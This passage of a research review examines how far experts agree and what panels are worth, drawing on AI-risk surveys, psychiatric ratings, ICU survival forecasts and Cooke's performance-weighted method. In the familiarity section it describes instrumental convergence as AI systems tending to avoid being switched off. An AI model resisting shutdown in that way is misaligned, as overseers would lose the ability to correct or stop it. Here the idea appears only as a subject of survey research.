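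That conclusion may be too strong, because the scale combined separate questions. A 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis, and a 4 meant that it stated the AI's role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that recommended a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fits neither description, so one psychiatrist could reasonably choose 4 and another 2. Splitting the scale into two items would show how much of the disagreement was about values. Ninety minutes of training is also short compared with the eight hours that brought two physical-therapy students to near-perfect agreement, though their task had clearer rules.

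The most lenient psychiatrist had 4 years of clinical experience, the middle one 13 and the strictest 8, so strictness did not rise steadily with experience. With only three psychiatrists, who also differ in specialty, the study cannot show much about seniority either way. It shows that qualified specialists can disagree, but it included no trainees, so it cannot show that they would have agreed more.

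### Comparing experts by role and subject

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
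| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed far more from the other two groups than those groups did from each other. But all the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they may have shared teachers and reading as well as a profession. People who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to go into safety work, so their work may not have caused their views.

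*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of a much larger panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant. However, the questions were mostly about how fast AI will advance and spread, and people who expect the same progress can disagree about how dangerous it would be.

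The panel's members still disagreed a good deal as individuals. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for 51 percent of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The split would be even if, for example, two experts' best guesses were 20 and 40 percent and each had a standard deviation of 10 points around their own guess. Since the professions gave similar forecasts, most of the disagreement between experts must have been among people in the same profession.

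Comparisons between experts and the public depend on which experts take part. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts rated the personal risk at 19.3 on average and the public at 34.7. The experts also thought it much less likely that AI would destroy humanity (−76.0 against −19.8). These academics worked on AI in general, whereas the Delphi panel consisted of people who study its risks. The academics and the panel answered different questions, but a government could get quite a different impression of what AI experts think depending on which group it consulted.

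The experts' risk ratings were also more spread out than the public's, with a standard deviation of 63.1 against 56.4. Brauner and colleagues interpret the wider range of expert answers as a sign of more nuanced judgement. That may be right, but the figures pool ratings of many scenarios, so they don't show whether experts disagreed more about any given scenario. Because each person rated only 15 of the 71, each scenario had about 25 expert ratings and 230 public ones. Averages of 25 ratings vary more by chance than averages of 230, which would make the experts seem to distinguish more sharply between scenarios even if they did not.

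### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also asked how well people knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

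The gap was wider for scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Fifteen percent of the people familiar with it agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. Concern could equally come first and lead people to read the research. Familiarity also overlaps with role, because safety researchers both know the research and are worried. To separate familiarity from role, Field would have to compare academics who know the arguments with academics who don't.

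In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about AI or other technologies, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Their beliefs barely changed, whichever text they read. This is only slight evidence against Field's explanation, because reading a short extract is a weak substitute for knowing the literature.

Senior AI experts may be unfamiliar with safety arguments and may have spent little time thinking about catastrophic risk. Academics had the most professional experience in Field's sample, with a median of about five years, yet 70 percent of them had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

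### Years, rank and citations

Older surveys come closest to a comparison by seniority. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of matching them. The median answer was 50 percent among the most-cited AI authors who replied, 55 percent among members of a Greek AI association, 60 percent among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 90 percent among those who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence.

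If citations measure seniority, the most senior group's answers were close to those of one group of researchers and far from those of another, so a person's community seems to have mattered more than seniority. But the question was about progress, not risk, and medians do not show whether the most-cited authors agreed more among themselves.

A well-known 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes its results for one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. As in the Delphi study, a minority with high estimates raised the mean. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent. The audience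 was not a sample of experts, but the gap shows how much the result can depend on who chooses to attend or reply.

The surveys since then have collected some information about seniority without doing much with it.

| Study | Comparison by specialism or role | Information on seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Specialists rated their own risks | Whether experts met the entry criteria |
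| Field | Large gap between safety researchers and others | Years of experience, but no comparison with beliefs |
| Murphy and colleagues | Small differences between professions | Main findings compare professions, not career stages |
| Brauner and colleagues | Experts against the public | Years, publications and self-rated expertise, but main findings treat experts as one group |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Three psychiatrists with different outlooks | 4, 8 and 13 years of experience, with no trainees |

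The Delphi study's published participant table lists region, type of organisation, gender and area of expertise, but not seniority. Of the 272 experts, 228 met both entry criteria, so the criteria do little to distinguish between them, and someone with two years in a post counts the same as someone with twenty.

The Delphi data are public, so other researchers could test the effect of seniority if the files record each expert's years of work or number of publications. They would have to compare seniors and juniors on the same risk, because the two groups may have chosen different subjects. The test could reliably detect only large differences. If the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities split evenly into seniors and juniors, and each group had a standard deviation of 27 points, the groups' average probabilities of catastrophe would have to differ by about 14 points for the test to have an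 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The first round would be best for measuring agreement, because the experts had not yet seen each other's answers. Comparing it with the third round would show whether juniors moved further towards the group than seniors did, as temporary members of the FDA's committees seem to have done. Brauner and colleagues' data are also open, and half of their experts had five years' experience or less, so splitting them by years would give two groups of reasonable size. A comparison by reputation would be much weaker, since only nine described themselves as recognised authorities.

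Accuracy is harder to test than agreement, but researchers can score forecasts of AI progress once the outcomes are known. Murphy and colleagues asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60 percent, with a quarter of the experts above 81 percent and another quarter below 30. If the event happens, a forecast of 81 percent has a squared error of 0.036 and a forecast of 30 percent has an error of 0.49. If it does not, the errors are 0.66 and 0.09.

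One question is not enough to distinguish skill from luck, but the panel answers new questions every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help identify which experts update best on new evidence. Researchers could also use the panel's answers to test whether senior members are more accurate than junior ones, though a panel that recruits prominent people may have few juniors. Someone who forecasts AI progress well may still not be able to judge the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how people and institutions respond to that progress.

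## What agreement among senior experts is worth when judgements are combined

A hospital that asks four doctors about one patient, or a government that consults a panel on AI risk, has to combine several ratings into one figure. The reliability of the average depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes, which nobody can tell from the ratings alone, though people tend to trust the average when the ratings are close. They also tend to take close ratings as a sign that the experts know their subject, an inference psychologists have argued about since the 1970s.

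### Whether experts have to agree

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1974 that agreement is part of what makes people experts. According to Broomell and Budescu's summary in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), he argued that experts should judge the same case the same way twice, pick out the same evidence, and weigh it in similar ways. Einhorn's own data fit the last condition poorly, because expert pathologists reading biopsy slides weighted what they saw very differently.

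Two pathologists who give opposite diagnoses of the same patient cannot both be right, so disagreement can show that an expert is wrong. But James Shanteau and David Weiss argued that agreement with other experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. A whole profession can share an error, and a reviewer who notices a flaw that everyone else has missed will disagree with all of them.

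How much agreement to expect depends on how accurate the judges are. The algebra in Broomell and Budescu implies that if two judges' ratings each have a correlation of v with the truth, their correlation with each other must be at least 2v² − 1. For judges at 0.9 the minimum is 0.62, so very accurate judges do have to agree, as Einhorn thought. For judges at 0.7 it is about zero. Most of the risk judgements that researchers have checked, including those of the professionals who judged written cases and of the military pilots, fall well below 0.7. At that level, disagreement is not evidence that any of the judges is inaccurate. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since two judges can agree perfectly at any level of accuracy.

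The dispute matters most where nobody can check the answers. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term "respect-experts" for people whose standing depends on their peers' respect because no outcome can confirm their judgements. They rely heavily on the shared norms of their profession. Agreement then reinforces itself, because a junior who judges cases as the seniors do is likely to earn their respect, become a senior and add to the agreement. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, where the researchers could check the answers, peer regard was a poor guide to accuracy.

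### Comparing judges with themselves

Weiss and Shanteau's alternative needs neither a right answer nor a second expert. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that a good judge must tell different cases apart and must treat similar cases alike. They combine the two in a ratio, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination has a looser meaning here than in forecasting, because the judge only has to rate different cases differently, whether or not the differences are right. To compute the ratio, a researcher shows the judge each case at least twice. Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average ratings across cases, multiplied by the number of times the judge rated each case. Inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case, averaged over cases.

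In this invented example, three reviewers each rate three projects twice on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reviewer | Project A | Project B | Project C | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 13.5 |

The first reviewer's average ratings are 1.5, 3 and 4.5, with a variance of 2.25, so discrimination is 4.5. The repeated ratings have variances of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.33, so the ratio is 4.5 / 0.33, or 13.5. The second reviewer is just as consistent but hardly separates the projects. Random scatter would produce a ratio near 1, so the second reviewer's 1.5 is not evidence of skill.

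The third reviewer scores as well as the first while ranking the projects in the opposite order. So a high ratio doesn't show that a judge is good, although good judges should have one. Broomell and Budescu criticise the index for leaving out accuracy. They also think its definition of discrimination is too narrow when many related pieces of evidence bear on a case, because two cases that look different may deserve the same rating.

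The ratio tracks accuracy to some extent. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites a test on experienced golfers, whose accuracy is easy to measure. Ranking the 12 golfers by the ratio had a correlation of 0.68 with ranking them by how close their putts came to the target. Ranking them by closeness to the group's average shot had a correlation of 0.89, so agreement was the more useful guide when the group as a whole was skilled.

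Mellers and colleagues asked superforecasters (the top 2 percent of entrants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament), less accurate forecasters and undergraduates to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" in statements about world events. They tested whether people were consistent, giving a phrase much the same meaning whatever the event, and whether they were discriminating, putting "almost certain" far from "almost impossible". The superforecasters did as well as or better than the other two groups on both.

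The ratio may not rise with seniority. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. Scores did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. Either the ratio doesn't measure what pilots learn from flying, or rating written scenarios doesn't use that knowledge.

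Even so, an organisation can measure the ratio when it never learns the outcomes. The only extra work is repeating a few cases, which can reveal large inconsistencies. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 family doctors estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written patients, five of whom appeared twice. In 13 percent of the repeats, a doctor's two answers differed by more than 20 percentage points.

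### Why seniors can share their errors

Senior members of a profession often took similar courses, use similar methods and read the same reports, so they may well overlook the same things, and averaging cannot remove the errors they share. Broomell and Budescu quote correlations between experts' ratings of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Part of this correlation is to be expected, since accurate experts will give similar ratings. How much averaging helps depends on the correlation between their errors rather than between their ratings.

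Suppose n experts are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of r. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 how many fully independent experts they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel's effective number of independent experts is one expert's error variance divided by the error variance of the panel's average. If five seniors are each more accurate than five juniors but make more similar mistakes, the senior panel has the smaller effective number.

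| Measure | Five seniors | Five juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of one person | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Correlation of errors (r) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spread of their ratings | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Effective number | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Error variance of the average | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Each senior's error variance of 1 consists of 0.8 that all the seniors share and 0.2 that is personal. Averaging five seniors divides the personal part by five, to 0.04, but leaves the shared part unchanged, for a total of 0.84. Each junior's error variance is 1.5, of which only 0.3 is shared. Averaging five juniors cuts the other 1.2 to 0.24, for a total of 0.54. Averaging more seniors would never bring the error variance below 0.8, while averaging three juniors would bring it to 0.70.

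Someone who saw only the ratings would prefer the seniors, whose spread is a sixth of the juniors'. Research that Broomell and Budescu cite suggests that most people would choose the seniors, because people are highly confident in opinions that advisers share.

The seniors' average would be better if the juniors' errors had a correlation above 0.45. Seniors' errors also need not be more correlated than juniors'. In the model of private experience, experience makes a panel more diverse, with the correlation falling from 0.8 after five cases to 0.2 after 80, the exact reverse of the invented panels. Seniors are more likely to resemble the invented ones where long training under shared rules has shaped their judgement more than their own cases have.

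Broomell and Budescu modelled each judge's rating as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, with some random error. Agreement between judges usually depended more on how closely the pieces of evidence were related than on how similarly the judges weighted them. In a simulation of thousands of judges with four different styles of weighting, the ratings still agreed closely, because all the judges were looking at the same evidence.

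They also tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who estimated the value of real players from statistics alone. Where the statistics largely repeated one another (an average correlation of 0.74), the judges' estimates correlated at 0.88, and the model had predicted 0.92. Where the statistics overlapped less (0.27), the estimates correlated at 0.61, and the model had predicted 0.60. However, the groups were tiny, and one judged batters while the other judged pitchers.

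The best estimate of the correlation between experts on real panels comes from *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which analysed forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, all of quantities whose true values later became known. Cooke recorded where each true value fell within the expert's stated range of uncertainty, and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts on the same panel. If the experts' errors are correlated to about the same degree, a panel of 11 is worth 2.2 independent experts, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 2.6.

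### Two doctors in training against one senior doctor

Poses and colleagues (1990), in *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?*, tested averaging doctors' estimates on 269 successive admissions to intensive care. Within 24 hours of each admission, three doctors separately estimated the patient's chance of leaving hospital alive: an intern or resident, a critical care fellow (a doctor in advanced training in that specialty) and the attending physician in charge. The researchers compared the estimates with whether each patient survived.

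| Judge | Brier score (lower is better) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intern or resident | 0.126 | 0.83 |
| Fellow | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| Attending physician | 0.119 | 0.86 |
| Average of resident and fellow | 0.117 | 0.85 |

Each of the two junior doctors was significantly less accurate than the attending physician. The average of their two estimates was slightly but significantly more accurate than the attending's by the Brier score, better calibrated, and about as good at telling survivors from those who died.

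Averaging residents' and fellows' forecasts reduced the error only because the forecasts differed. For any two forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the average of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. The squared error averaged 0.1265 for residents and fellows separately and 0.117 for their combined forecasts, so the mean squared difference between their forecasts must have been about 0.038. This means they typically differed by nearly 20 percentage points about the same patient.

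The title slightly overstates the result, because a critical care fellow is not really a novice in an intensive care unit. The margin over the attending physician was also only 0.002, and the study compared two opinions with one. Two attending physicians might have done better than both, unless their errors were very similar.

Winkler and Poses (1993), in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, compared four types of physician and found that those with the most experience and expertise did best overall. All four types were reasonably well calibrated, but the types that did better were more able to distinguish patients who would survive from those who would not. Accuracy improved on average as the researchers combined two, three and then four estimates, but combining only the two types that did best individually gave the most accurate estimates.

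### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Cooke's method, also called the classical model, identifies the best judges by testing them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low figure, with a 5 percent chance that the true value is below it, a middle estimate, and a high figure, with a 95 percent chance that the true value is below it. *Is every expert equal?* (Harkema, 2022) sets out how the model scores these estimates.

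The three figures divide the possible values into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. To measure how far the observed shares (s) depart from the expected ones (p), the model adds up s × ln(s / p) over the four bands and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance.

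With 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert whose ranges are much too narrow, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores about 0.006.

Experts could protect this score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product. Even with three times the other's information score, the overconfident expert above would get only about 3 percent of the weight, and the other would get about 97 percent.

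Weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, point out that any method that ignores performance assumes that differences in scores are luck. Harkema tested that assumption on 50 studies by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, to create imaginary experts. If only luck were involved, the best real expert would do no better than the best imaginary one. Luck could not explain the differences across all the studies combined. It could explain them when the health studies and the policy studies were tested separately, but each of those groups was smaller, which made a real difference harder to detect.

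According to Cooke, combining experts' judgements with performance weights works better than weighting them equally, both on the questions used to set the weights and on questions held back for testing. In 49 studies, the typical error was 2.2 times the true value with performance weights and 3.8 times with equal weights.

The method of combining the estimates affected the error far more than the weights did. Both of those figures come from merging the experts' full ranges of uncertainty and taking the middle of the result. When Cooke averaged the experts' middle estimates instead, the error was 1,472 times the true value, mostly because of a few absurd answers. If four experts estimate a leak at 10, 12, 15 and 20 litres and a fifth says 5,000, the average is about 1,011. Average ratings on a five-point scale cannot be this far off, but average estimates of deaths or costs can.

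The case against performance weights is that a short test measures skill poorly. *Wisdom or Madness* reports an average of 14 calibration questions. By contrast, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that the tournament organisers picked superforecasters after seasons of about nine months and more than 100 questions. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* describes how simple methods that treat experts as equally skilled often perform well, because errors in estimating skill and correlation can reduce accuracy by more than the weights improve it.

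The calibration score is especially vulnerable to this. A perfectly calibrated expert's score depends only on luck and is about as likely to be 0.1 as 0.9. Of two such experts with equally narrow ranges, one would get at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time. Seriously overconfident experts usually score near zero. The weights should therefore be much better at removing bad judges than at ranking good ones, and Harkema's results also suggest this. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and close colleagues, and Cooke was one of Harkema's supervisors.

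Cooke's panels also provide a test of Einhorn's claim. Agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. Members who tended to succeed or fail on the same questions as their colleagues were better calibrated than other members on panels that were accurate as a whole, but worse calibrated on panels that were not. Similarly, consensus among the auditors of banks and natural-resource companies was a guide to accuracy only when they knew the industry well.

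There is little direct evidence on whether seniority predicts the weights. Cooke and Harkema compared panels by size, subject and number of questions, but not by their members' rank or years of practice. The nearest evidence suggests a weak link at best. Karanikas and Kaspers found most of their experienced pilots too unreliable to serve as experts, so long experience did not guarantee a high weight. Superforecasters were chosen for accuracy alone, and none were specialists in the questions they answered. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30 percent.

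### Choosing a panel

People who assemble panels rarely know anyone's error variance, but a simple calculation shows how much it helps if members' errors are weakly correlated. Suppose an organiser averages the ratings of a senior, whose error variance is 1, and one other person. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding the second person improves the result only if that person's error variance is below about 1.2. If the correlation is 0.2, the limit rises to about 2.4. In the invented panels, averaging the ratings of one senior and one junior, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, gives an error variance of 0.75, which is lower than for the average of all five seniors.

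In Broomell and Budescu's model, two people who weigh the same file differently add less to a combined judgement than two people who have looked at different files. A second senior expert from the same department is therefore often a worse choice than a less experienced person who has seen different cases. A safety committee could bring in different information by recruiting from several employers or disciplines, or by giving members different parts of the evidence to study before they rate. Some overlap in what members know is still useful, because a member who lacks an essential fact will make larger errors.

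Diversity among raters does not make up for a lack of knowledge. The psychiatric residents whose ratings of violence risk were barely better than chance would not have made a good panel in any number, especially if they all missed the same signs. Juniors are worth adding when they are only somewhat less accurate than seniors, as in the intensive care unit.

Calibration questions are harder to find for rare harms. An organiser can ask about nearby quantities, such as the number of laboratory accidents reported next year, but skill at those may not carry over to judging a catastrophe. Organisers can also weight experts by whether their probabilities are logically consistent, which doesn't require known outcomes. For example, an expert of any rank who gives a leak a 10 percent chance and a leak that injures someone a 15 percent chance has made an error that anyone can detect. Mellers and colleagues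 cite studies in which this kind of weighting improved the accuracy of the combined forecast by more than 30 percent compared with a simple average.
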